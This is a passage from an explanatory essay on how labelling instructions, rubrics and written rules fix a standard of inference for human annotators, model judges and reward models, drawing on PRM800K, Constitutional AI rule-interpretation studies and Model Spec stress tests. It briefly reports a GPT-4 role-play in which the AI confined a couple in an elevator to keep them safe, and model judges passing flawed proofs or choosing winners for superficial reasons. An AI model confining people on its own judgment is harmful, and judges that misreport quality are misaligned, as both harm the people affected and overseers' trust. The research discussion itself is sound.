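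Changing the rubric had little effect. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the human scores fell from 0.69 to 0.67, and its average error rose from 0.13 to 0.14. The judges became slightly stricter. The average score for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs fell from 0.957 to 0.926, and DeepSeek-V3 failed 16.1% of the proofs that experts had passed, up from 12.3%. Llama still passed 72.1% of the proofs that experts had failed. Gonzalez and colleagues call this rubric insensitivity and conclude that the models' own standards for a good proof largely override the instructions.

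This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The human experts graded only with the expert rubric, so nobody knows how much their scores would have changed under the stricter one. The small fall in correlation also doesn't show that GPT-5.2 Pro ignored its instructions. A judge that followed the course-specific rubric should agree less with people who were using a different one, but the two rubrics are quite similar in places. In the problem about neighbouring points, both give 0.9 to a proof that leaves out tracing the path back, and both give 0.75 to one that misapplies the neighbour rule without any sign that the author knows better. A judge could therefore follow both rubrics exactly and give many proofs the same score.

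Llama's results are stronger evidence for the researchers' view, because a judge that passes nearly three quarters of the failed proofs isn't following either rubric closely. Drawing the same conclusion about the other judges would require human graders to use both rubrics on the same proofs.

### When the experts have the same model answer

Graders might agree more if they could compare each proof with a reference solution. In *GTBench* (2026), Nader, Aljabea and colleagues tested this on 11 graduate problems in graph theory, which five models each attempted with two prompts. Three experienced graders of graduate mathematics scored every answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. Each then converted their own scores to "correct" or "incorrect", so they could differ over whether a partly correct proof was good enough.

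Kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.83 between pairs of human graders, and from 0.48 to 0.64 between a human and the model judge, GPT-4o. The best human pair therefore agreed much more than any human did with the model, though the lowest agreement was the same in both groups. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, so its figures are weak evidence about current judges.

When Mistral Large 3 answered 11 problems without being told to reason step by step, GPT-4o passed three of its proofs (27%), while the human graders passed 12% on average. Nader and colleagues attribute the difference to proofs that the humans considered incomplete or not rigorous enough, though the sample is small.

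Writing out more steps doesn't necessarily make a proof easier to accept. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers averaged 3,976 words, and 7,611 when the prompt told it to reason step by step, while GPT-5's averaged 243 and 310. The human graders had trouble finding the main argument in Gemini's answers and passed only about a fifth of them, though many of those proofs may have been wrong. Human readers need the author to leave out some steps, even though a computer proof checker can work through thousands of tiny ones.

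## How do labelling instructions and written rules fix the standard?

Graders differ over how large a gap they will accept. A project can try to make their labels consistent by setting the limit in writing, but it first has to decide whether it wants consistency. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, people give their own view, and the dataset works like a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one view that the project has written down, whether or not they share it. An office needs descriptive labels if it wants to know how visitors understand its badge rule, and prescriptive labels if it wants a chatbot to enforce the rule as management understands it.

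The choice affects what a disagreement means. In a prescriptive project, either an annotator has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and the project can fix both. In a descriptive project, the annotators may hold different views or one may have made a mistake, and there is no official answer to check against. Röttger and colleagues worry most about projects that never choose, because the resulting labels neither represent a range of views nor consistently reflect a single one. Much NLI data seems to come from such projects. The NIST guidelines, for example, leave each annotator to imagine what a typical reader would infer.

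Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on hate speech. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

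Agreement of 73.9% gives a kappa of only 0.20 because one label was much more common than the other, so two annotators would have agreed on about 67% of posts by chance. The detailed guidelines made a large difference, but the short definition had no visible benefit. Annotators who received only the definition tended to disagree about the same posts as those who gave their personal feeling, which suggests they were using their own views too.

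If judgements of inference work the same way, telling annotators to mark what "logically follows" won't make them apply a logician's standard, and detailed guidelines may not either. Kalouli and colleagues still disagreed fairly often when applying guidelines they had written themselves. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines in 2021, but Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that no guidelines can cover every case and that annotators have to use their own judgement in the gaps.

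### Thirty seconds and no pencil

PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released in 2023, shows in detail how instructions can set a standard of inference. Its solutions came from a version of GPT-4, so it is dated, but its labelling instructions are public. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) used it to train a process reward model in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Labellers read solutions to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and marked each step positive, neutral or negative, which the instructions called "great", "okay" and "bad".

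A great step had to be correct, fit the steps before it, show some insight and be easy to verify. OpenAI told labellers that checking should take no more than about 30 seconds, or longer if they were rusty in that area of mathematics. They could use a calculator for simple sums and look up a theorem if a quick search would find it. If they felt they needed paper and pencil to check the step, they were to mark it bad, because the solution hadn't explained it well enough.

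Suppose a solution contains the step

x⁴ + 4 = (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2)

This is correct for every x, so replacing one side with the other is formally valid. A labeller who recognises it as a case of the Sophie Germain identity can approve the step at once. Someone who doesn't know the identity might find it online and also approve the step, or might try to work it out by hand and mark the step bad. The instructions don't specify what the labeller should try first.

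These rules are unusually specific about bridging assumptions. A solution may leave one out if a labeller can confirm it quickly with a calculator or a search engine. This standard differs from plain reading because a likely conclusion isn't enough, and from formal validity because a certain conclusion can still fail. "Bad" therefore covers false steps and true steps that are hard to check, and a reward model trained on the labels learns to score both low.

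You can't tell from the label alone which fault the labeller found. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) describes this as a general problem with prescriptive annotation. Annotators rarely record which guideline they relied on, so the connection between guidelines and examples is lost. It proposes recording the guidelines with every label. In PRM800K, that would have distinguished steps that were wrong from steps that needed a pencil to check.

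### The missing case

The instructions also cover solutions that leave something out. One example solves x² + x = 0. The first step rewrites the equation as x(x + 1) = 0, which is good. The second assumes x is not 0 and divides by x to get x + 1 = 0. This is also good, or perhaps only okay, because it may leave the reader wondering about x = 0. The last step gives the answer x = −1, which is bad because 0 is also a solution.

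A logician would put the fault in the same place. The division step covers only values of x other than 0, and it is correct for those values. The error comes afterwards, when the solution leaves out the case x = 0.

In a second version, the task is evidently to prove that every solution is an integer. The author repeats the same steps, notes that −1 is an integer and writes "QED". That last line is bad because the proof omits the case x = 0. If the author adds that 0 is also an integer, every line is good.

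Here the conclusion is true, and a reader could supply the missing case in about a second, so the solution would easily pass the 30-second test if that were the only test. But OpenAI also required the last line to complete the solution, however easy the missing part was. Labellers therefore had to be fairly tolerant of gaps within a step but reject a solution that left out a case at the end. Under the QEDBench rubric, which allows one small oversight, a grader might have passed the same proof.

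OpenAI's labelling instructions left some limits vague. For example, a solution for the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ might list the powers of 2 one by one. Each line is true and the early ones help, but later ones only delay the observation that the last digits repeat. Labellers were to switch from "great" to "okay" somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰, and OpenAI told them they needn't be "100% systematic about these gray areas".

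### Hiring for one standard

Labellers also had to pass a test before the main phase of the project. Each one labelled 30 questions on which researchers had marked the steps that could reasonably count as incorrect, and OpenAI admitted only those who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. It then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each round of work, removed labellers whose quality fell too far, and prepared teaching material about common mistakes.

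Screening labellers by their agreement with the researchers' answers is a sensible way to exclude careless people, but it also excludes careful people with a different standard. In a hypothetical test of 30 questions with one judgement each, the researchers might accept eight steps that skip some algebra. A strict labeller who rejects those eight but agrees on everything else would match 22 answers, or 73%, and would be rejected. Nie and colleagues largely avoided this problem in ChaosNLI by checking annotators only on items with near-unanimous answers.

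Agreement among the remaining labellers is therefore partly a result of hiring, so it can't show that mathematically competent people in general would read the instructions the same way.

Two other features of the task may have made the labellers stricter. They could see the correct final answer, and about 87% of the solutions they saw in the main phase were wrong. Someone who knows a solution fails will probably read it more suspiciously. Labelling also stopped at the first bad step, so a strict labeller who rejected a terse but correct step early on would leave the real mistake further down unlabelled.

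### What changes when neutral steps change sides

Lightman and colleagues kept the neutral label so that they could decide later whether to treat it as positive or negative, and they tried both. For each of 500 test problems, they took up to 1,860 solutions, selected the one with the highest reward model score, and checked its final answer. To score a whole solution, they either multiplied its step scores or took the lowest one.

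| | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The largest effect of moving the neutral steps is 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500. Whether this means the standard hardly matters depends on what "neutral" meant. The paper's main text describes it as a label for ambiguous steps, such as subtly misleading ones. The appendix and the instructions define it as a label for steps that are correct and easy to check but make no progress. In an example that OpenAI published with the data, a labeller gave it to a first line that only restated the problem. If most neutral steps were like that, moving them changes how the reward model treats padding, not how it treats gaps in the reasoning.

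To test strictness, the researchers would have needed to move the steps that were correct but hard to check. Those steps are among the negatives, and the label doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

Multiplying the step scores also penalizes authors who spell everything out. If every step has a 99% chance of being correct, a solution with 20 steps scores 0.82 and one with 40 steps scores 0.67. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias against longer solutions. This bias conflicts with their own instruction that authors break the work into steps that are quick to check.

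### Agreement is not validity

Better instructions can make experts agree more. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests how well models judge answers to questions about images. The researchers paid experts $250 an hour to label the longer answers, and three experts judged whether each answer was correct. All three agreed 61% of the time in early rounds and 75% after the researchers revised the instructions.

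When three people split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees, so agreement between pairs rose from 74% (0.61 + 0.39/3) to 83% (0.75 + 0.25/3). Some of the gain may have come from practice or a different mix of examples, because the researchers compared successive rounds rather than randomly assigned groups.

The main change was to tell annotators to look for major errors and omissions. This made the standard stricter, since a mathematical solution with logical gaps would now count as inadequate even if nothing in it was strictly wrong. But annotators were also told to ignore minor or debatable problems, which made the standard more lenient on those points. In a pilot round, some had objected that a liquid on a garage floor might be oil rather than water, when the image didn't show which it was. The researchers don't report whether annotators accepted more or fewer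 answers overall.

The final instructions, as printed in the paper, also contain a mistake. Under "major errors", they define a reasoning error as "fully addressing the question with accurate reasoning and a consistent final answer", which, read literally, makes good reasoning an error. Even these instructions therefore presumably relied on the experts' ordinary understanding of what was meant.

The extra agreement does not by itself make the labels more valid. If a project told annotators to accept every step that contains an equation, they would agree almost perfectly and the labels would be useless. Röttger and colleagues call agreement a useful but noisy measure of quality in prescriptive projects, which seems right if quality means that annotators are following the guidelines. But evidence on whether the guidelines describe a good standard has to come from somewhere other than the labels.

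There is some evidence of this kind for PRM800K. The reward model trained on its labels chose a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for one trained only on whether final answers were correct. The two models had different training data, so the gap may not be due only to the labels, but the labels clearly carried useful information about mathematics. But Lightman and colleagues didn't compare different instructions, so a limit of ten seconds or two minutes might have worked better than thirty seconds.

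*Multimodal RewardBench* uses experts' labels as the reference. When an answer to a knowledge or mathematics question reached the right result, experts also checked its reasoning, and the researchers discarded about 40% of the remaining examples because of flaws the experts found. That percentage depends on what the experts counted as a flaw. The tested models' scores also depend on this to some extent, because a model could lose points for objecting to a gap that the experts thought minor. The best model matched 72% of the labels.

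### Rewriting the rules for models

Developers also write rules for how models should behave, and other models often judge whether a response complies. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model compares responses against written principles, which serve as its labelling instructions, and its judgements become training data.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a model can draw different conclusions from the same written rules. GPT-4 played an elevator operator that had to obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction. After a passenger told it about a deadly virus and a lockdown, it shut a couple in the elevator to keep them safe. It later released them on the grounds that holding them longer might do more harm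 than good.

In a larger test, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude and took 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. Five openly available models judged whether the chatbot's response complied with a rule. To save computation, the researchers tried all 56 rules on 1,000 scenarios and only the five most disputed rules on all 5,000.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios tested. For two rules, including one that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of scenarios. These numbers are less dramatic than they look, because a single dissenting model counts as disagreement. If each of five models independently departed from the usual verdict 13% of the time, they would fail to agree in about half of cases.

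He and colleagues then tried to reduce disagreement by rewriting rules. They prompted a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, with 12 interpretive strategies based on legal theories and canons, and treated the results as 12 interpreters. They measured disagreement by entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of interpreters who think the response complies. Entropy is 0 if they all agree, 0.41 if they split eleven to one, and 1 if they split evenly. Another model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that lowered the entropy without, in the view of most of their seven human reviewers, substantially changing the meaning.

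| Original: a response must… | Revised: a response must… | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
| respect privacy, family, property and similar rights | not infringe on them | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 → 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 → 0.033 |
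| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 → 0.016 |

These are large reductions, but the new torture rule doesn't mean the same as the old one. If a user asks for a soup recipe and gets one, the response complies with the revised rule because it doesn't promote torture. It's unclear whether it complies with the original, because it doesn't discourage or oppose torture either. A reader who considers the rule's purpose would pass it, but a literal reader might not. Most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with torture, so this ambiguity probably explains much of the original disagreement, especially as the judges could answer only yes or no and couldn't say that a rule didn't apply.

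A duty to oppose something is stronger than a duty not to support it, because silence satisfies only the weaker duty. He and colleagues recognise that this edit changed the meaning, although their discussion swaps the old and new wordings. Most of their reviewers didn't consider the change substantial. A reviewer who asks whether one rule follows from the other would call it substantial, but one who asks whether both rules express the same attitude to torture might not. So the check on the rewriting also depends on a standard of inference.

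Entropy near 0 can also mean either that almost every response complied with a rule or that almost none did. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches what its author intended.

### Prescribing how to read a rule

In their other approach, the researchers kept the rules unchanged and told the five judge models how to interpret them. They tested 12 strategies, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose, and gave all five models the same strategy each time. On each of the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models received no strategy. Without one, the models tended to read the rules broadly, though this varied by rule.

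The benefit also varied by rule. Many strategies increased agreement on the rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did on the one about humanity's benefit. One of the 12 strategies was negative implication, the canon behind the lawyer's reading of the badge rule. In a separate analysis, it was among the strategies that most often brought out differences in how Qwen applied the rules.

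Limiting interpreters to fewer strategies can increase disagreement, although He and colleagues reason that, at least in theory, it can't. If eleven strategies lead to "yes" and one leads to "no", the entropy is 0.41. Limiting the interpreters to the "no" strategy and one "yes" strategy raises it to 1. Only a single strategy that everyone applies in the same way guarantees agreement.

Models can also disagree for reasons other than strategy. A rule about recognising a right to equality was one of two that broke consensus among the five models in over 85% of scenarios. Yet when He and colleagues tested Qwen alone with 12 strategies, its verdicts on this rule barely changed and were the most stable across all 56 rules. The reported reductions in entropy from rewriting the rules also come from Qwen alone, so they show that its verdicts came to depend less on the strategy but don't establish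 that different models would agree.

### Three evaluators, one specification

Longer and more detailed rules don't remove the problem. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave the whole document to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had each judge whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied. Claude flagged 48.1% of them as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.42. The researchers had designed the scenarios behind these responses to set one value against another, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary requests.

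Strictness can't explain most of the disagreement between Claude and o3, although Claude looks stricter. If Claude had simply used a lower threshold for flagging, it would have flagged everything o3 flagged plus another 12.6% of the responses, and the two would have disagreed on 12.6% rather than the actual 32.5%. Assuming that agreement means both flagged a response or both passed it, Claude flagged about 22.5% that o3 passed, and o3 flagged about 10% that Claude passed.

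In one disputed case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that avoided evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college. The response gave a detailed outline without the two topics. o3 rated the response compliant because nothing in the outline was false, but Claude rated it as breaking the requirement to be factually accurate because it left out well-established theories.

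Claude and o3 had the same outline and rules but differed on whether an outline can mislead through what it omits. An ordinary reader may take a curriculum offered as preparation for college to imply that it covers what a student needs, which would be false. Read more literally, the outline makes no such claim. Yet Claude was more lenient when a user asked how banks assess loans. It accepted an educational example of a risk model, while o3 flagged the lack of a disclaimer about financial advice.

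Zhang and colleagues report that most of the disagreements they checked came from different interpretations rather than oversights. They suggest using such cases to find where a specification needs clearer definitions or more examples. Their results also depend a good deal on the choice of evaluator. Among the scenarios on which OpenAI's models differed most, all five models failed in 9.7% when a majority of evaluators had to flag a response, and in 49.4% when one evaluator was enough.

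### When one reading hides the others

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that disagreement is often not a defect for clearer rules to fix. They use "ambiguity collapse" to mean a model settling on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the debate through which people would normally decide. In their view, He and colleagues treat disagreement as noise when it may reflect reasonable moral positions. Agreement among all models on what benefits humanity would worry Gur-Arieh and colleagues more, because it would make a contested choice look like a fact.

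They also doubt that definitions can fully fix the standard. A definition can't settle how upsetting a message must be to count as "harmful", even if it settles whether the word includes emotional harm. Nor can it settle how serious an omission must be to count as "major" in *Multimodal RewardBench*. OpenAI's 30 seconds only seems more exact, since labellers check steps at different speeds.

The objection is persuasive for terms such as "humanity's benefit", where people disagree about values and clearer drafting can't resolve the disagreement. But disagreement between models is weak evidence of reasonable disagreement between people. The 85% figure, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite, counts every scenario in which at least one of five models gave a different answer, and some of those answers may be errors or may have differed because the models had to answer yes or no about a rule that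 didn't apply.

The objection is also weaker against fixing a standard of inference for a particular set of labels. The label "not formally valid" names its standard, so someone who applies it to a step can still agree that a plain reader would accept that step. Problems arise when the label is only "bad" or "non-compliant" and a later user takes it for the only possible verdict.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful. Among other remedies, they describe a content moderation system in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes back to the people who wrote the policy. For example, a model might admit a visitor without a badge under one wording of the office rule and turn her away under another. The case would then go to the building manager, who could probably clarify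 the rule by adding the word "only".

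## What does a reward model learn from labellers who hold different standards?

Written rules reduce the differences between labellers but seldom remove them, so the labels used to train a reward model usually reflect more than one standard of inference. An ordinary reward model gets no information about who gave each label, and it can give each response only one score.

Suppose two responses reach the same correct conclusion. Response A spells out every step, and response B leaves a gap that a reader can easily fill. Plain readers find A tedious and prefer B 90% of the time, while strict readers object to the gap and prefer A 90% of the time. If 60% of the labellers are plain readers and 40% are strict, the chance that a randomly chosen labeller prefers B is

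P(B preferred) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards, from a probability to a score difference, gives the lead that training aims for:

r(B) − r(A) = ln(P / (1 − P)) = ln(0.58 / 0.42) ≈ 0.32

A reward model trained only on the plain readers' labels would score B above A by ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, and one trained only on the strict readers' labels would score A above B by the same amount. A model trained on both groups' labels scores B slightly above A, as if every labeller were nearly indifferent, although none of them is.

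If plain readers make up only 45% of the labellers, the pooled figure falls to 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.46, and A leads by 0.16. These numbers are illustrative, but whenever two groups lean in opposite directions, there is some mix at which the winner changes. Changing the mix of labellers can therefore change which response earns the higher reward, even though the responses and everyone's views of them stay the same. Even a small lead can matter a lot, because a developer who uses the reward model to pick the better of the two responses will get B every time with a lead of 0.32, just as with a lead of 2.2.

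Other differences between labellers do less harm. If a labeller takes two points off every response, the differences between scores don't change. If labellers carelessly flip 20% of their labels at random, a 90% preference becomes 74% and the difference in scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.0, but the same response still scores higher. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that if unrecorded influences add the same kind of random variation to every response, the pooled model still ranks responses by their average score. Strictness about inference is different because it lowers the scores only of responses with gaps in their reasoning.

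Using models as labellers doesn't avoid the problem. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged answers one assertion at a time, with kappas from 0.58 to 0.77. Their disagreements came from systematic differences in strictness, which the benchmark resolves by majority vote. But if three judges differ only in strictness, the majority verdict is always the middle judge's, so replacing one judge can change the standard.

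### Strong minorities and half-filled gaps

The pooled model also gives little weight to how strongly a minority feels. Suppose 70% of labellers are plain readers who prefer B 75% of the time, and 30% are strict readers who prefer A 98% of the time. B wins because 53% of the pooled labels favour it. But in log-odds, the plain readers' labels put B ahead by 1.1 and the strict readers' labels put A ahead by 3.9, so A leads by 0.4 when the two are averaged by group size.

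With more than two responses, the result also depends on which ones the labellers compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled training ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here means a response's average chance of being preferred to the other responses in the data. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally large groups and three responses. When the third response rises from 2% to 4% of the alternatives in the comparisons, the other two swap places in the ranking, even with unlimited data.

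Pooling labels can also favour a compromise. In another of their examples, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The long and short summaries have the highest average scores, but the medium one narrowly wins on Borda count. Similarly, strict and plain labellers could together teach a reward model to prefer an answer that fills half the gap.

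These examples show what can happen but not how often. Shirali and colleagues also trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on simulated labels from three groups with different preferences about length. The pooled model agreed with the groups' average score on 89.6% of test pairs.

The average of the labellers' judgments is a reasonable target if the aim is to please as many people as possible. It makes less sense for judging whether a conclusion follows, since averaging a logician's standard with an ordinary reader's doesn't produce a standard that anyone could apply to a new argument.

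### Accepting every step and rejecting the conclusion

Pooling can also produce labels that contradict each other. Suppose three annotators check a two-step argument, and each accepts the conclusion only if both steps hold.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Annotator 2 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Annotator 3 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
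| Majority | Accept | Accept | Reject |

A majority of annotators can accept both steps of an argument and reject its conclusion, even when each annotator is consistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. They illustrate it with a court that must find a defendant liable if a valid contract existed and he breached it. One judge accepts both points, and the other two each accept a different one. If the judges vote on liability, the defendant is found not liable, but if they vote on each point separately, both points pass and he is found liable.

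List and Pettit prove that no voting procedure can guarantee a consistent result if it lets each voter hold any consistent set of views, treats all voters alike, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

A process reward model trained on the majority's step labels would learn that both steps are good, while a reward model trained on the majority's verdicts would learn that the argument fails. The labels contain no mistakes to correct, so the developer has to resolve the conflict by deciding which set takes priority.

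Keeping the vote shares helps a little. Each step in the table has two thirds of the votes, and multiplying these gives 0.44, which is closer to the one third who accept the conclusion. But multiplying step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did with the model they trained on PRM800K, can give a figure that is too high or too low. Suppose ten annotators check ten steps and every step gets nine votes. The product is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, but nobody accepts the whole argument if each annotator rejected a different step, and nine out of ten accept it if one very strict annotator rejected every step. The second pattern is plausible because annotators do seem to have stable habits. The vote totals are the same in both cases, so a project has to record who gave each label to tell them apart.

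Something similar happens when models look for flaws. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested six panels of models that searched for flawed steps in written reasoning. When a majority had to flag the same step, 86–93% of the flagged steps were real flaws, but the panels found only 38–63% of the flaws. The models seldom flagged the same step. Some may have noticed the same flaw but disagreed about where it began, so this isn't a pure case of the dilemma. Still, the majority vote made the reasoning look sounder than the individual models had judged it.

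### What preference labellers disagree about

In ordinary preference data, labellers disagree about many things besides inference. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets with individual votes. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. Leaving aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference, annotators disagreed about the winner on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

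The researchers read samples of these split pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement. A pair could have more than one.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
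| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

None of the ten causes is disagreement about what follows from what, so the study doesn't show how common such disagreement is. Most of the disagreement it recorded concerned style or underspecified tasks. This is partly because the prompts were mostly open-ended requests from real users, such as whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and few requests like that depend on a chain of reasoning.

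Disagreements over inference could still be hidden in other categories. In the example of responses A and B, the strict labellers prefer the longer response, so someone who saw only the two texts and the votes would probably attribute the split to verbosity. The "errors" category could also include missing steps that only some labellers considered a fault.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how reward models score pairs of responses that annotators disagreed about. Ideally, the two responses in such a pair would get similar scores. But one model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings, separated the responses almost as widely when annotators strongly disagreed (1.34 points) as when they agreed on a winner (1.57 points). When the majority called a pair a tie, the gap was 0.86 points.

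The researchers also checked whether a small score gap could identify pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. For all the ordinary reward models, this test did slightly worse than guessing, and training on every vote instead of the majority label made little difference. This complicates the pooling calculation, which predicts a small gap on split pairs. The calculation assumes the model fits the pooled probability for each pair exactly. With only a few votes per pair, a real model has to predict disagreement from the text, and these models apparently couldn't.

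A model judge was similarly decisive, naming a winner on 73.8% of split MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of pairs where annotators agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named one slightly less often for split pairs (57.3%) than for agreed pairs (64.6%). On a separate set of ambiguous requests, responses that answered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10 under model judging, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. A chatbot that asked whether the badge rule was meant to be complete might therefore lose to one that explained both readings.

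Giving judges a way to report conflict only partly solves the problem. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested panels of three model judges on fact-checking items, some with evidence on both sides. Even when the judges could label the evidence as conflicting, the panels often picked a side. In almost half of those cases, one judge had used the label and the other two had outvoted that judge. Letting a single such vote block a verdict raised the share of conflicting items the panels recognised to 89%, but lowered their accuracy on one-sided evidence from 78% to 67%.

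Zhang and colleagues suggest testing general ability only on items where people largely agree. This is sensible if people disagree about formatting, but if they disagree about inference, it would remove the items that show which standard a model uses. PASCAL did much the same in 2005 when it dropped disputed pairs.

### The right winner for different reasons

A reward model can also match people's choices for different reasons. Newer reward models often write out their reasons before choosing a winner, so researchers can compare those reasons with people's. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, using HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which expert annotators had explained their choices. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. The researchers then asked 19 models to choose a winner and list their reasons, and another model counted how many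 of the human points each list contained. The paper calls the average share of points recovered "rationale consistency".

In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. The human expert preferred response B and gave four reasons, including that response A left out the product's name and exceeded 100 characters. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B, but o3's explanation included only three of the expert's reasons and o3-mini's included none. The reasons in o3-mini's explanation were that B used emoji and described its advertisements as under 100 characters.

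Across the dataset, o3 and o3-mini chose the right winner about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4. The researchers trained a reward model that earned a reward only when it chose the right winner and gave matching reasons. Its rationale consistency was 37%, compared with 25% after training on winners alone, and it scored 3 and 7 percentage points higher on two reward-model benchmarks.

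These results are good evidence that a correct choice can rest on superficial cues, but weaker evidence that a reason is wrong when it doesn't match the expert's. Hong and colleagues found that NLI annotators often agreed on a label while giving different kinds of reasons, so a second human expert might not recover all of the first one's points either. A score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how a second expert would score. The researchers also built a creative-writing test with three annotators per item, but removed every item on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 207 of 350.

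Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *RIGHTDIFF*. Their reward model first lists the differences between two responses and sorts them into material and immaterial ones. It then writes a rubric from the material differences, applies it to each response and chooses a winner. As in the earlier work, it earns a reward only if it picks the right winner, and the size of the reward depends on how well its list matches a reference list.

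| | Correct winner | Reference evidence recovered | Correct without matching evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Rewarded for the winner only | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Rewarded for the winner and the evidence | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

Rewarding the model only for picking the winner barely changed its accuracy but made its reasons match the reference lists less closely. Chen and colleagues say the full method recovers the differences that people actually use. But a language model wrote the reference lists for training and for this test. Human labels served as a filter, and the test contains only pairs the annotators had agreed on.

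That filter could set the standard of inference without anyone choosing it. A difference counts as material if it affects factual correctness, the validity of the reasoning or compliance with the request, so the result depends on how the model writing the lists interprets "validity". If the model applies a plain reading and a strict annotator preferred the other response because of a gap in the reasoning, the model's verdict won't match the human label. The filter then discards the example, and the reward model never trains on the strict annotator's label. Length also counts as immaterial unless the user asked for it, so a model could classify the extra steps in response A as padding.

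### Scores with a spread

Another remedy is to let a reward model represent disagreement directly. Siththaranjan and colleagues call their version distributional preference learning. In its simplest form, the model gives each response an average score μ and a spread σ, which reflects how much the score depends on things the model can't see, such as who the labeller is. The chance that a labeller prefers B is then

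P(B preferred) = Φ((μ_B − μ_A) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ(x) is the chance that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. For the pooled figure of 0.58, the fraction in the outer brackets must be about 0.2. An average lead of 0.2 with a combined spread of 1 gives that fraction, and so does a lead of 2 with a spread of 10. We therefore can't tell from one pair of responses how much labellers disagree.

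Comparisons with other responses give the model more information. If B often loses to poor answers and often beats excellent ones, its score probably varies a lot from labeller to labeller. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave some responses a value that depended on a hidden coin flip, and the model correctly assigned those responses a wide spread of values.

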